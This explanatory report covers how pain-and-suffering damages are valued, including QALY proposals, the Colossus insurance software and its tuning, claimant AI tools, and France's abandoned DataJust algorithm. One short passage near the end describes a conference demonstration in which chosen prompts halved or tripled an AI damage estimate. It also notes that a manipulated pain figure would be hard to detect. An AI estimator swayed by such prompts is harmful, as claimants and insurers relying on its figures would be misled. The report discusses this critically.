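The Greek and German claimants with paralysis were 40% and one-third to blame for their accidents. If the courts reduced the awards in proportion, the full sums would have been about €213,000 and €225,000, still only half the QALY figure. An Italian court awarded a paralyzed 18-year-old €1,024,128, which Karapanou and Visscher thought too high. But most of the awards they found were lower than their estimates, often much lower, and they concluded that courts should award more.

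That conclusion depends on the price put on a QALY. The Dutch awards imply a price of about €12,700 per QALY for the paralysis, €10,800 for the leg and €6,200 for the five-year-old who went deaf and received €42,543. If an ordinary hearing aid helps the child, the yearly loss is only 0.145 and the implied price rises to about €12,000. So these awards may have been reasonably consistent with one another, and "too low" only if one thinks a QALY is worth more than about €12,000.

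The weights are also rough. Karapanou and Visscher took them from studies of medical treatments, including cataract surgery and care for diabetic foot ulcers. Estimates of the yearly loss from an amputation ranged from 0.26 to 0.49, depending partly on whether the comparison was with people whose ulcers had healed or people who had never had one. The second comparison may better fit someone who loses a healthy leg in a crash, and using it would almost double the award. Karapanou and Visscher acknowledge such problems and note that health economists designed QALYs to compare treatments, not to set damages. They still think QALYs are a better starting point than past awards.

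Karapanou and Visscher suggest two ways to introduce their method. Lawyers could base their claims on QALY research, so that any higher awards the courts granted would gradually enter the tables of past cases. Or courts could replace those tables with ranges calculated from QALYs. Either change would raise insurance premiums, but Karapanou and Visscher argue that unpredictable risks are harder to insure than large ones, and that their method would make awards more predictable.

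### Weights without prices

A court can use such surveys to compare injuries and leave someone else to set the price. *Rationalizing Noneconomic Damages* (Studdert, Kachalia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a schedule of this kind for the United States as an alternative to caps on damages. *Feasibility of a Health-Utility Approach to Quantifying Noneconomic Losses from Personal Injury* (Carvalho, Fish and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 4,129 Australians.

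Each participant read about pairs of people with different permanent conditions and said which person had the better quality of life. The 48 conditions were all typical of road or workplace claims. Participants were told to think about relationships and leisure as well as health, and to ignore money. A statistical model placed two conditions close together if participants split evenly between them, and far apart if nearly everyone chose the same one.

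Participants who saw the same pair twice gave the same answer 80% of the time. Richer and poorer households produced almost identical average weights, with a correlation of 0.997. This fits the earlier evidence that people agree much more on how bad things are than on what dollar value to give them, though averages can hide a lot of disagreement between individuals.

Mental illness ranked very high, with weights of 0.88 for severe depression and 0.76 for severe anxiety, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for severe chronic pain. Many compensation schemes pay little or nothing for psychological harm, so their priorities seem to differ from the public's.

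These weights run from 0 to 1, as QALY weights do, but on a different scale, where higher numbers mean worse injuries. Carvalho and colleagues set 0 at a mild fracture, roughly where compensation begins in Australian schemes, and 1 at a severe spinal injury at the neck, which brings the maximum award. If the maximum were $500,000 and awards rose in proportion to the weights, severe depression would bring $440,000. A government could change the maximum without changing how the injuries compare.

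The researchers also compared 30 of the conditions with ratings under the American Medical Association's guides, which many compensation schemes use. The public's weight was higher for 23 of them, with the biggest gaps for neck and back pain. The two scales have different endpoints, which could explain part of this, so a higher weight doesn't mean much by itself. But different endpoints don't easily explain why the gaps were small for amputations and large for pain. The guides emphasize damage that a doctor can observe, and pain often involves little observable damage.

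### Getting used to an injury

*Pain and suffering awards* describes people with paraplegia or blindness as quickly returning to nearly normal happiness. If that is right, healthy people who imagine these conditions overestimate how miserable they would be, and awards based on the public's weights are too large.

Suppose an injury takes away 0.4 QALYs in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in each of the next eight. The total loss is 1.4 QALYs, or £42,000 at £30,000 per QALY. Someone who assumed that the first year's loss would continue for all ten years would get 4 QALYs, or £120,000.

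Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007), in *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, take the argument furthest. They criticize hedonic damages, an American term for compensation for lost enjoyment of life, as distinct from physical pain. They argue that courts award these damages because people without disabilities see disability as a tragedy, whereas most people who become disabled do not experience it that way. In their view, large awards for a ruined life reinforce pity for disabled people, distract from the social barriers that cause much of the harm, and make it harder for the injured person to adjust.

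Bagenstos and Schlanger would therefore award no damages for the effect of a disability on enjoyment of life. They would still award damages for physical pain, medical care, assistive technology, personal help, and whatever else a disabled person needs to take part in community life. They don't want to save defendants money, and say that the total might well be higher than claimants typically get now.

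The case for abolishing hedonic damages depends partly on the claim that people who acquire a range of disabilities typically suffer little or no permanent loss of enjoyment of life. Hiller reviewed the research in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* and concluded that this claim is probably untrue. If people recover only part of their former happiness, the evidence supports reducing hedonic damages but not abolishing them.

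It also depends on whether an award is for lost happiness alone or, as *Pain and suffering awards* holds, for lost abilities too. In *Emotional Adaptation and Lawsuit Settlements*, Huang (2008) makes a related reply to the claim that injured people settle for less because they adapt during a long lawsuit. They may be suing for justice or revenge, and a better mood doesn't give them either. The philosopher Amartya Sen, whom Bagenstos and Schlanger quote, also worries about trusting contentment, because people can learn to bear a burden so well that they overlook it. A wrongdoer shouldn't necessarily pay less because the victim is resilient. Bagenstos and Schlanger accept that contentment can mislead in some settings, but think courts should take disabled people's own view of their lives seriously.

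QALYs fall somewhere between these positions. A cheerful wheelchair user would still report on the EQ-5D-5L that they cannot walk, so the lost ability would lower the weight even though the mood item showed no problem. But the size of the reduction usually comes from members of the public imagining life in a wheelchair, which is the judgement that Bagenstos and Schlanger distrust. Karapanou and Visscher suggest that courts could allow for adaptation by using weights from patients alone or by raising the discount rate. Patients' weights seem the better option, since a higher discount rate would also shrink awards for pain that never eases.

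*Pain and suffering awards* suggests dividing the valuation into three judgements and giving each to the group most competent to make it. This looks more promising than having either patients or the public make all three. Patients know best what a condition is like to live with, but that gives them no special authority over what a QALY should cost.

### Claimants who are already disabled

Critics have long objected that QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives. If a year with a disability is weighted at 0.6, ten more years of life count as 6 QALYs for someone who has the disability and 10 for someone in full health. A health service that maximized QALYs would have a reason to save the person in full health first.

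The same arithmetic could enter injury claims. Suppose a hospital's negligence shortens two patients' lives by ten years each, and one patient is in full health while the other has a disability that gives each year a weight of 0.6. At £30,000 per QALY and without discounting, the patient in full health would get £300,000 and the disabled patient £180,000. A court would probably struggle to defend that difference to the disabled patient.

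Raising the weight would help this patient but hurt others. If the weight for the disability rose from 0.6 to 0.8, perhaps because researchers asked people who have it to rate it, the lost decade would count as 8 QALYs instead of 6. But someone whose weight was 0.9 before an accident caused the same disability would lose only 0.1 QALYs a year instead of 0.3. No single weight can count disabled lives as nearly as good as other lives and also count becoming disabled as a grave loss.

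A court could avoid the dilemma by counting every lost year of life as a full year, whatever the victim's health, and using the weights only to compare non-fatal injuries. Deaths and injuries would then no longer be valued on one consistent scale. That would be a serious flaw for a health service trying to get the most health from its budget, but a court has a different job and could reasonably accept it.

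### Grief

Grief fits the method worst. A mother whose child has been killed may report no trouble walking or washing on the EQ-5D-5L. She may be unable to do her usual activities for a while, and she may be severely anxious or depressed. Those answers would lower her quality-of-life weight, but no item covers the death of someone she loved. The "pain or discomfort" item may not capture her grief either, since most people would probably take it to mean bodily pain.

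If her quality-of-life weight fell by 0.2 for two years and then recovered, she would lose 0.4 QALYs, or £12,000 at £30,000 per QALY. This is fairly close to the £15,120 that English law fixes for bereavement, but only by coincidence. The calculation prices two years of depressive symptoms, so a father who kept working and reported no symptoms would get nothing for the loss of the same child.

Researchers could design a questionnaire with items on bereavement, or describe bereaved people's lives and ask the public to compare them with other conditions, as Carvalho and colleagues did for injuries. Either method would capture more of the loss. But a time trade-off, one of the usual survey questions, would ask parents whose child has died how many years of their own lives they would give up to be free of their grief. Many would give up years to have the child back but would refuse to give up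 even a day to stop grieving, because they think grief is the right response to the death. Their answers would imply a weight of 1, which means no loss in quality of life.

Karapanou and Visscher leave fatal accidents out of their proposal because these require different economic tools, such as estimates of the value people place on small reductions in the risk of death. Those tools can produce a figure for a death, but the figure reflects what people would pay to protect a life, not how much the survivors suffer.

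## Colossus and later software in insurance claims

Most injured people get an offer from an insurer, not a figure from a judge or jury, and a claims adjuster has to decide how much to offer for pain. PropertyCasualty360 quotes a 1997 case in which the court remarked that valuing such damages was "no more precise or predictable than throwing darts at a board". Insurers used to deal with this by "round-tabling", in which their most experienced people met, looked at settlements and verdicts in similar claims, and agreed on a value.

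Colossus was meant to give each adjuster the kind of help in valuing a claim that a round table of colleagues would give. *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012) traces the program to an Australian government insurer that was losing money in 1988 and wanted to reduce its payments. An American company, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), later acquired it. By about 2011, nearly a quarter of the 100 largest American insurers used it, according to the claims industry group CLM. Mark Romano knows the program well because he used to be the top Colossus expert at Allstate, one of America's largest car insurers, but he is not neutral, since he wrote *Low Ball* for a consumer group that campaigns against how insurers use it.

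### From medical records to an offer

The most detailed official description is in the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), which includes an agreement between Allstate and state regulators. Together with Romano and Hunter's account, it shows how the program produced a figure:

1. The adjuster chose from about 600 injury codes and entered details such as visits to each kind of doctor, medication, tests, restricted movement and the prognosis.
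2. About 10,000 rules turned these entries into severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands.
3. A curve turned the points into dollars for pain and suffering.
4. The program added medical bills and lost wages, then subtracted the claimant's share of the blame. The adjuster had typed in all of these.
5. The adjuster saw a recommended range, with the bottom usually 20% below the top.

Suppose a driver's whiplash scores 1,500 points, which the curve converts to at most $6,000. Bills and lost wages of $4,000 bring the total to $10,000. If the adjuster thinks the driver was 10% to blame, the top of the range falls to $9,000 and the bottom is $7,200.

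The result depends heavily on the adjuster's entries. Romano and Hunter give the example of a patient who may need more treatment. An adjuster who codes the injury as resolved gets a lower figure than one who codes it as a continuing complaint.

Colossus's valuation of a claim can depend heavily on the data entered. *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must* (Plitt, 2013) describes a court case involving a claim against Allstate that an adjuster valued at $50,000 to $60,000. Colossus first gave a range of $11,624 to $13,824. Two days later, with different entries, it gave $50,760 to $61,060, almost exactly the adjuster's estimate. The claim settled for $80,000.

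Plitt doesn't explain why the entries changed. But the Insurance Services Office, which sold a competing program, told potential customers that many adjusters learned to answer Colossus's questions to get the figure they wanted. Some described this as knowing how to "outsmart Colossus". An adjuster who does this is using the program to justify a figure they have already chosen.

Plitt, an insurance lawyer, lists factors that Colossus could not account for, including the reputation of the claimant's lawyer and especially bad conduct by the person at fault. Adjusters had to judge for themselves whether witnesses were credible and whether the accident had caused the injury. In another case Plitt describes, the claimant complained that the formula ignored how an injury affects a particular person. A program that counts treatments is also likely to undervalue the claims of people who put up with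 pain and rarely see a doctor.

### Why tuning decides the outcome

Severity points measure how bad injuries are relative to one another, and each insurer set its own curve to convert the points into money. When an insurer bought Colossus, its experienced adjusters first agreed on values for a set of hypothetical claims. The insurer then ran past claims through the program and compared the recommendations with what it had paid. Later, it periodically updated the curve using recent settlements, a process known as tuning. By 2010 Allstate had 119 tuning regions, so the same injury could be worth more in one part of a state than in another.

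To check a curve, the insurer calculated

payment rate = total paid / total recommended.

If Allstate paid $11 million on claims for which Colossus recommended $10 million, the payment rate would be 1.10. Under the rules Allstate agreed to in 2010, it would normally adjust the curve if the rate was below 0.98 or above 1.02.

Tuning matters more than any single adjuster's decision because it affects every claim at once. If an insurer tunes the software to value injuries 20% lower, the value of a whiplash injury falls from $6,000 to $4,800 and that of a serious back injury from $60,000 to $48,000. A claimant would have no way of noticing, because the back injury still brings ten times as much as the whiplash and adjusters enter the same codes.

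Leaving claims out of the sample can also keep offers low. Suppose the program recommends $10,000 for each of ten claims. Nine settle for that amount, but the tenth claimant holds out and gets $20,000. The payment rate is 1.10, so the curve should rise. If the insurer drops the tenth claim as unusual, the rate is 1.00 and the curve stays where it is. The insurer may have a good reason to drop it, such as a higher payment because the driver was drunk, which the program can't consider. But Romano and Hunter say that some insurers left out jury verdicts to lower the recommendations.

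Documents from a class action against CSC and several insurers show that some companies wanted lower payments. Romano and Hunter quote CSC's 1996 tuning manual, which lists "the desired projected savings" among the grounds for a tuning decision. According to an Allstate memo, the company's tuning was about 20% below the average its regional offices had been paying. A guide for CSC's consultants suggested replacing the word "savings" with "a more vague term such as 'consistency'".

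Romano and Hunter picked these extracts to support their case, but the extracts are in the companies' own words and are strong evidence that saving money was a goal. They don't prove that the lower payments were unfair. Allstate had data suggesting that its injury payments were rising faster than inflation and other insurers' payments, so it may have been paying too much before.

A Colossus figure is closest to a predicted award, but it predicts what people will accept from this insurer rather than what a court would order. Some people accept a low offer because they need the money for rent. The insurer then includes their settlements with everyone else's when it next tunes the software. *Low Ball* (Consumer Federation of America, 2014) argued that the effects of past tuning therefore persist unless the insurer starts from scratch.

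### The regulators examine Allstate

In March 2009, after years of lawsuits and complaints, state regulators led by Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began examining Allstate's handling of injury claims. The examiners spent more than 8,500 hours on the work, reviewed over a million pages of documents and received data on nearly two million claims. Allstate was using Colossus for about half of its car injury claims.

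The regulators reported no "institutional issues" of underpayment but wanted closer oversight of the software. James Wrynn, who headed New York's insurance department, said Allstate had not tuned Colossus consistently across its regions (Insurance Journal, 2010). His deputy Steve Nachman told Hemenway (2010) that Colossus had been a "black box to regulators" and did not always reflect recent settlements. He also told CLM that regional managers had too much discretion over tuning and that some had left out important data, such as jury verdicts.

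Nachman's criticism is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, which reports no evidence of "improprieties" in any particular tuning or choice of claims. Perhaps the regulators thought the managers had been careless rather than dishonest.

The finding about underpayment is weaker than it sounds. The regulators had planned a third phase in which examiners would read individual claim files, but decided it was unnecessary. Without the files, the examiners could not systematically check whether adjusters had entered lasting injuries as resolved. The agreement therefore makes no finding about the payment of any particular claim, and it also sets no standard for how much Allstate should have paid.

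Allstate settled over 90% of its Colossus claims within its "evaluation range". A senior employee and the adjuster set that range together, so the percentage doesn't show how closely settlements followed Colossus.

Allstate admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, mainly to train their examiners in reviewing claims software. None of it went to claimants. Allstate also promised to:

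- tell claimants that it might use Colossus
- tune every region under the same written rules, aiming for a payment rate of 1.00 with no more than half of claims settling above the recommendation
- audit its tuning and data entry
- let adjusters depart from the Colossus figure, and not reward them for settling above or below it.

The regulators were to check compliance every year until the end of 2015.

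Romano and Hunter also wanted Allstate to give claimants the program's full report. That would have been much more useful than a notice that Allstate may use Colossus, because claimants could have seen and objected to mistakes, such as an adjuster marking a painful neck as resolved.

### The case for consistency

Insurers mainly defend Colossus by saying that it treats similar claims alike. CSC's Ed Charlton told CLM that the software makes valuations more consistent and less subjective. The regulators agreed that claims software could make settlements more objective and efficient, and Nachman saw nothing wrong with the idea if insurers "do it right". When the Consumer Federation of America answered its critics in 2012, an industry representative accused it of setting up "straw men" (PropertyCasualty360, 2012).

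The defence has some force, because two adjusters who enter the same codes in the same region get the same figure, unlike mock jurors who watch the same trial. But the complaint about tuning is about bias, which consistency doesn't correct. A curve that is 20% too low still gives consistent figures. And if adjusters choose their entries to get the figure they want, the program may not remove the variation between adjusters either.

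Romano and Hunter quote a 2005 email in which a CSC employee doubted that customers had spent millions of dollars "just to get consistent".

In the two lawsuits that Plitt describes, claimants argued that Allstate acted in bad faith by using Colossus, meaning that it dishonestly avoided paying what it owed. Both lawsuits failed, largely because the adjusters had offered more than the program recommended. Plitt points out that this leaves an honest adjuster who agrees with the program in an awkward position, and advises adjusters to write down their reasons. The advice is sensible, but notes written partly to protect the insurer in court are weak evidence of independent judgement.

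### Software for claimants

Claimants' lawyers now have valuation software too. EvenUp sells AI-written "demand packages", which set out a client's injuries and losses and the sum sought from the insurer. Its software extracts injuries, procedures and treatment dates from medical records. To support the sum, the company draws on more than 250,000 verdicts and settlements and on per diem (daily rate) analysis. An adjuster may read this analysis even where courts keep it from juries. The demand can also anchor the negotiation.

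Investors expect these tools to spread. In late 2025 EvenUp announced a valuation of more than $2 billion, and its competitor Eve announced one of more than $1 billion. The ABA Journal's *Personal injury lawyers find 'massive opportunity' with AI* cites a survey in which 37% of personal injury lawyers used generative AI at work, compared with 31% of all lawyers.

Some law firms get their figures from people instead. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements*, reports that they now test cases on as many as 1,200 online mock jurors, who cost less than $60 each. A book promoting the method describes a child abuse case in which the defence offered $15 million. The mock juries suggested that even a poor result at trial would bring $77 million, and the real jury awarded $485 million. The research probably helped the lawyers decide to refuse the offer. But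 one case, chosen by people selling a book, is weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts usually are.

People without a lawyer can use free online calculators. LegalZoom's *What could your injury claim be worth?* gives a "realistic settlement range" in about two minutes, based on the type of accident, the injuries and the state. The range may help someone who has no idea whether $3,000 is a reasonable offer. But two minutes of questions can't capture much of what makes one person's injury worse than another's, and a range that is too low could lead someone to accept a bad offer.

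### Insurers' newer systems

Insurers are also using newer AI, though much of what they have announced concerns tasks other than valuing injuries. *Allstate Introduces Large Language Model, ALLIE* (Hemenway, 2026) reported that Allstate introduced its own language model in August 2026. By November, ALLIE was handling millions of service calls, according to the company's chief executive, quoted in *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

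Reading medical records is closer to valuation, because the details taken from them determine the figure. According to *After the Rush to Build* (Lomond, 2026), many insurers have built tools for this but struggle to keep them accurate on live claims. *The AI Arms Race in Claims* (Mingopoulos, 2026) says that claimants' lawyers are using AI to produce demands in volumes unthinkable two years earlier, and it promotes tools for testing those demands. Both articles are sponsored content aimed at insurers, so their sponsors have an interest in making the problem sound urgent.

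If both sides use AI, their figures might move closer together. In *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026), a developer at a claims app says this is already happening with property damage. But the article also reports that Timothy Wieneke, who runs a property claims company, showed a conference how particular prompts could halve or triple an AI estimate for the same work. Wieneke did not test a figure for pain, but one manipulated by prompts would probably be harder to detect, because pain has no equivalent of the material and labor prices that anyone can use to check a roof estimate.

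### Do these tools change what people get?

Nearly all the figures on this question come from people with something to gain. EvenUp advertises higher settlements, and law firms that use it have made similar claims. One such claim appears in Morningstar's *Fielding Law Group Cuts Case Handoff Time by 90%*, a press release promoting EvenUp. On the other side, Jergler's *Bodily Injury Is Now A Big Share of Auto Claims Payouts* (2026) covers a report from CCC, which sells data and services to the car claims industry.

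| Software | Reported effect on payments | Who reported it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | About 20% lower on average | CSC | Sold Colossus |
| Colossus, after some years | 1% to 7% lower for most insurers | Insurance Services Office | Sold a competing program |
| EvenUp | Up to 30% higher | EvenUp | Sells the product |
| EvenUp | Up to $3,000 more per case | Fielding Law Group | Customer, in a promotional release |
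| Generative AI in general | Part of a 21% rise over two years | CCC | Sells to the claims industry |

"Up to" describes the best result, so a product that raises settlements by "up to 30%" could do nothing for most clients. A before-and-after comparison at one law firm also can't separate the software's effect from the effects of rising medical costs or a better mix of cases. A fair test would use the tool on a randomly chosen half of the claims and compare their settlements with the rest.

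CCC's evidence that AI has raised injury payments is weak. Payments began to climb at about the time generative AI became popular, and in a survey 41% of law firms reported using such tools, up from 28% in 2025. Rising medical expenses may be a simpler explanation, based on figures in the same report. The average medical expenses that claimants submitted rose from $24,300 to $32,300 in the three years to early 2026, or about 10% a year. Average injury payments also rose about 10% a year over two years. AI may still have contributed by helping lawyers find bills they would have missed, but the figures can be explained without it.

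AI could raise insurers' total costs without increasing anyone's settlement. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) reports that cheaper preparation lets lawyers take cases that were once too small to be worth the expense. If that is right, some injured people who would previously have got nothing now get $5,000. The article relies on a ratings agency, a risk firm and an insurance defence lawyer, and gives no measurement of the effect on payments.

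Insurers and the vendors that sell software to claimants' lawyers both think AI is pushing payments up, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. The vendors want to sell software, and insurers have an interest in blaming lawyers' tools for higher premiums.

### Sums that nobody publishes

The figures used in settlements affect more people than court awards do, because most claims settle, but they are much harder to check. Bovbjerg and colleagues could study 898 jury verdicts because they were on record. Allstate alone gave regulators data on about two thousand times as many claims, but the agreement made the examination papers confidential.

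Because a bad verdict is visible, the losing side can appeal it and researchers can compare the award with others. A small change to a tuning curve might cost claimants far more in total than one bad verdict, without anyone outside the company knowing. If an insurer settles 100,000 injury claims a year and pays an average of $8,000 for pain, lowering the curve by 5% would save it $40 million a year. Each claimant would lose $400 on average, too little to justify a lawsuit even if they found out.

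The two sides also have unequal information. An insurer knows what thousands of people with similar injuries have accepted, and a lawyer may have access to a large private database. An injured person without a lawyer has only the insurer's offer and perhaps the result of an online calculator. Regulators could narrow this gap by making insurers publish typical payments for pain by injury, severity and region, without naming anyone. A person with whiplash could then see whether an offer was unusually low, and researchers could see whether an insurer's payments had dropped after it changed its software.

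## DataJust, the French attempt at an official algorithm

In March 2020 the French government authorized the justice ministry to develop DataJust, an algorithm that would read court decisions and work out what courts award for each kind of harm. According to the AI news site ActuIA, the developers hoped that victims could use these public figures to weigh insurers' offers "with full knowledge of the facts", and that lawyers and judges would find comparable cases more easily. The ministry abandoned the project in January 2022 without releasing a tool.

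The idea came from a draft reform of liability law that the ministry published in 2017. *Datajust* (Deleris, 2020), written by a ministry official, explained that compensation varied a lot with the cause of the injury, whether the victim settled or sued, and which of France's two court systems heard the case. Administrative courts hear most claims against public bodies, such as public hospitals, and civil courts hear most of the rest. The draft therefore provided for an "indicative reference", a guide to typical awards for nonpecuniary harm that judges could depart from. The government would revise it every three years to follow the average award.

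French lawyers and judges already used guides of this kind, such as the "Mornet" reference, but none was official. Replying to Corneloup, a member of parliament, in *Mise en œuvre DataJust*, the ministry complained that practitioners used these guides without any transparency for the people affected. It wanted a free and reliable guide that victims, lawyers, judges and insurers could consult. In England, judges and barristers write such a guide, but the French ministry hoped software could do much of the reading needed to compile one.

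### What the decree allowed

The decree of 27 March 2020 gave the ministry two years to develop the algorithm. The official text, JORF's *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (2020), lists four purposes:

1. to evaluate past and future public policy on civil and administrative liability
2. to draw up an indicative reference for personal injury compensation
3. to inform the parties and help them estimate what a victim could claim, so that more of them settle
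4. to inform judges who decide these claims.

The data would come from appeal decisions made between 2017 and 2019 by the administrative courts and the civil chambers of the ordinary courts. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, and its highest ordinary court, the Cour de cassation, would remove the parties' names and send the decisions to the ministry. The ministry could then record dates of birth, places of residence, injuries, medical histories, jobs, incomes and criminal convictions. People could not object to this use of their data, but the ministry had to erase the data within two years.

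The decree covered only development. In *Création de l'algorithme DataJust*, the ministry told another member of parliament, Luquet, that it would need a second decree before offering the tool to the public.

### From a judgment to a range

DataJust sorted harms using the Dintilhac list, the standard French classification of the heads of damage in injury cases. A group led by the judge Jean-Pierre Dintilhac wrote it in 2005. The list separates financial losses from nonpecuniary harm, and temporary harm from harm that remains after "consolidation", when the victim's condition stabilizes. Its nonpecuniary heads include pain, disfigurement, the loss of leisure activities, sexual harm and relatives' grief, but the list gives no amounts for any head.

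French judges usually set a separate sum for each head of damage. This gave DataJust an advantage over studies of American verdicts, where the records often showed only a total.

The ministry's civil law department described the process to injury law specialists in June 2022. According to the slides, Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau's *DataJust* (2022), it worked like this:

1. The team collected injury decisions from the two high courts and sorted them by the cause of the injury, so that it could leave out claims with their own compensation scheme, such as those for asbestos.
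2. Computer scripts cleaned each decision and divided it into the account of the dispute, the court's reasons and its orders.
3. Software searched the text for details of the victim, the accident, the injuries and their lasting effects. For each head in the Dintilhac list, it looked for the sum the victim claimed, the sum the other side offered, the sum the court awarded and the reasons.
4. Six jurists annotated the decisions, and people corrected and validated what the software had extracted. The machine learning system learned from the corrected examples.
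5. The results would feed a search engine, the reference itself and charts of statistics for the public.

Suppose a car hits a 34-year-old cyclist, and a medical expert rates her pain at 4 on the usual French scale of 1 to 7. She claims €25,000, the insurer offers €10,000 and the court awards €15,000. With enough cases like hers, DataJust could report that courts usually award between, say, €10,000 and €18,000 for pain at that level. Deleris said the reference would give such a range for each type of harm. The range is a predicted award, but people might treat it as a scheduled amount once the state had published it.

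### Fears of a tariff

Lawyers worried about this. Luquet passed on their fear that judges would stop considering each victim's history and award everyone similar sums. Corneloup added that insurers could use the reference to settle claims out of court, and that a system of averages would handle exceptional cases badly. Viaut argued in *Justice et transformation numérique* (2021), a journal issue from ENM, the French school for judges, that a prediction based on old decisions encourages judges to repeat them. He added that if judges feel obliged to follow the prediction, it comes true because they followed it.

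The ministry replied that the reference would be purely indicative and that victims would still be entitled to full compensation for their own losses. Some evidence suggests that judges would have felt free to ignore it. In *Décret DataJust*, four law scholars at the university in Savoie (Fathisalout-Bollon, Quézel-Ambrunaz and colleagues, 2020) cited research at their university in which judges often departed markedly from the Mornet reference. They expected the same with DataJust, and thought that lawyers could still argue every point.

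This is less reassuring for people who settle, because no judge considers whether their case is unusual. An insurer could present the middle of the official range as the normal amount, and a violinist with a damaged wrist might not realize she had good grounds to ask for more. But someone with an ordinary injury and a very low offer would have gained a lot from seeing the range. The lawyers' objection supports publishing the grounds for departing from a range alongside it more strongly than it supports publishing nothing.

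Sophie Ferry, who chaired the innovation committee of France's national bar council, said the council was "not opposed in principle" but could not support a project that lacked guarantees for people's rights and had not involved lawyers.

### The privacy challenge

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, gave the ministry two opinions before the decree. It warned that discrimination could bias the algorithm, according to Le Monde du Droit's *Datajust ou la loi de l'algorithme* (2022). It also asked to see the results and a detailed description of the algorithms if the ministry decided to make the tool public.

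La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights campaign group, asked the Conseil d'État to strike down the decree. In *Mémoire complémentaire*, its lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2021), argued that the decree's four purposes were too vague and that the ministry was collecting far more data than it needed, without anyone's consent. He questioned why an algorithm for valuing injuries needed the fees of the doctors who had examined the victim. He also objected to storing the number of each decision, because someone could use it to find the original judgment and the names in it.

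His argument that the Dintilhac list could achieve the same result as the algorithm without using personal data was plainly weak, because the list only names the kinds of harm. A victim who consults it learns that she can claim for disfigurement, but not how much.

The argument about excessive data was stronger. The ministry answered that it had to develop the algorithm to find out which data were useful, and that it would then pseudonymize the personal data it did not need, replacing identifying details with codes or labels. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's reply, *Mémoire en réplique* (2021), treated this as an admission that the ministry did not know whether the data were necessary. It also quoted the ministry's concession that the courts' automatic tools could not guarantee to hide the identity of every person mentioned in a decision other than the parties.

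The ministry was right that nobody can know in advance which details predict an award, but it could have started with a small sample, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh suggested, and requested the rest once it knew what to look for. His other suggestion, asking for consent, would have protected privacy better but made the statistics less reliable, since the people who agreed might have had different injuries or awards from those who refused.

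On 30 December 2021 the Conseil d'État rejected the challenge and upheld the decree, ActuIA reported.

### Why the ministry gave up

The ministry decided to stop DataJust two weeks after winning in court. ActuIA, citing the magazine Acteurs Publics, reported that the work had proved too complex and that studying and preventing bias in the algorithm would have taken too many resources. The ministry's own explanation, in the slides of June 2022, mostly concerns the judgments themselves.

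Some awards did not fit the Dintilhac list. Courts had compensated people for schooling they missed before their condition stabilized, and for "unpreparedness", the distress of suffering a medical complication without having been warned of the risk. Other decisions lacked the victim's date of birth, the date of consolidation or the severity scores for certain heads of damage. An award of €8,000 for pain is hard to interpret without a score, because whether it is generous or low depends on how severe the injury was.

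The sums could also be misleading. If a doctor's mistake costs a patient a 40% chance of avoiding an injury, a French court awards 40% of the full compensation. Suppose the pain is worth €20,000, so that the patient receives €8,000. Software that records €8,000 as the value of the pain will make the whole range too low. The correction is simple if the judgment states the percentage:

full value = sum awarded / share compensated = €8,000 / 0.4 = €20,000.

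The same problem arises when the victim is partly to blame or when several wrongdoers share liability. The team chose to enter the full amounts by hand and set some of these decisions aside for now. It also put harms not on the list in a separate group and excluded lump-sum compensation. These choices were reasonable, but they made the system depend on the manual work it was meant to reduce.

There were also too few decisions for the number of details that affect an award. Dividing cases by seven levels of pain, five age groups, four lengths of recovery and three types of accident, for example, would create 420 groups. Even 4,200 decisions would average only ten per group, and many groups of rare injuries would be empty. A statistical model can fill some of the gaps by assuming, for instance, that age has the same effect at every level of pain, but its estimate for a rare injury then depends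 heavily on that assumption.

The Savoie scholars had predicted most of these difficulties in October 2020. For an earlier study at their university, people had read more than 1,000 appeal decisions and filled in a form for each one. They had found courts that gave one sum for several heads of damage, interim payments that obscured the total, and some awards in francs instead of euros.

They also pointed out that the sample was unrepresentative. Most injury judgments never go to appeal, and those that do may involve unusual sums or disputed facts. The decree also excluded decisions from criminal courts, where many victims of violence receive compensation. Even if the algorithm had extracted the data from every decision correctly, its results could therefore have been a poor guide to what an ordinary victim receives.

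The ministry concluded that the software still needed a lot of human supervision and that existing techniques could not guarantee entirely reliable results. Its slides give no error rates, so they don't show how far DataJust was from being good enough. Entirely reliable results are a demanding standard, which the unofficial guides that French lawyers use can hardly meet either. But a government has reason to be more cautious than a private publisher, since victims and insurers would probably trust an official range more and check it less.

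### After DataJust

Hetzel (2022), a member of parliament, asked in *Justice prédictive DataJust* why the experiment had ended and what it had cost. He had also heard that the ministry wanted to keep the data, although the decree required it to erase them. Degois (2022), another member, asked in *Avancée du développement de DataJust* how the state would use the data for the public's benefit if the project failed. Both questions lapsed in June 2022, when the parliamentary term ended.

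The end of DataJust left practitioners with the unofficial guides, and the draft reform that called for an official one had still not become law. France has made more progress in publishing court decisions. A decree of June 2020 and an order of April 2021 set out when each level of court would put its decisions online, and the Cour de cassation and the Conseil d'État went first. Anyone, including legal software companies, can use published decisions to build a reference. That helps researchers more than it helps injured people, who still need somebody to turn thousands of judgments into a range of compensation amounts.

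### What newer language models could fix

The ministry's verdict applied to the techniques of 2022. Language models have since become much better at reading long documents, which would solve some, but not all, of DataJust's problems.

| Problem | Would a newer model help? |
|---|---|
| Civil and administrative courts use different terms | Yes, it can match different words for the same harm |
| Harms outside the Dintilhac list | Mostly, though people must decide how to classify them |
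| Awards reduced for shared blame or a lost chance | Yes, if the judgment states the reduction |
| One sum for several heads of harm | No, if the judgment doesn't divide it |
| Missing dates and severity scores | No, if they appear nowhere in the judgment |
| Few decisions | Partly, since it can cheaply read lower-court decisions too |
| Settlements missing from the data | No, because most are confidential |

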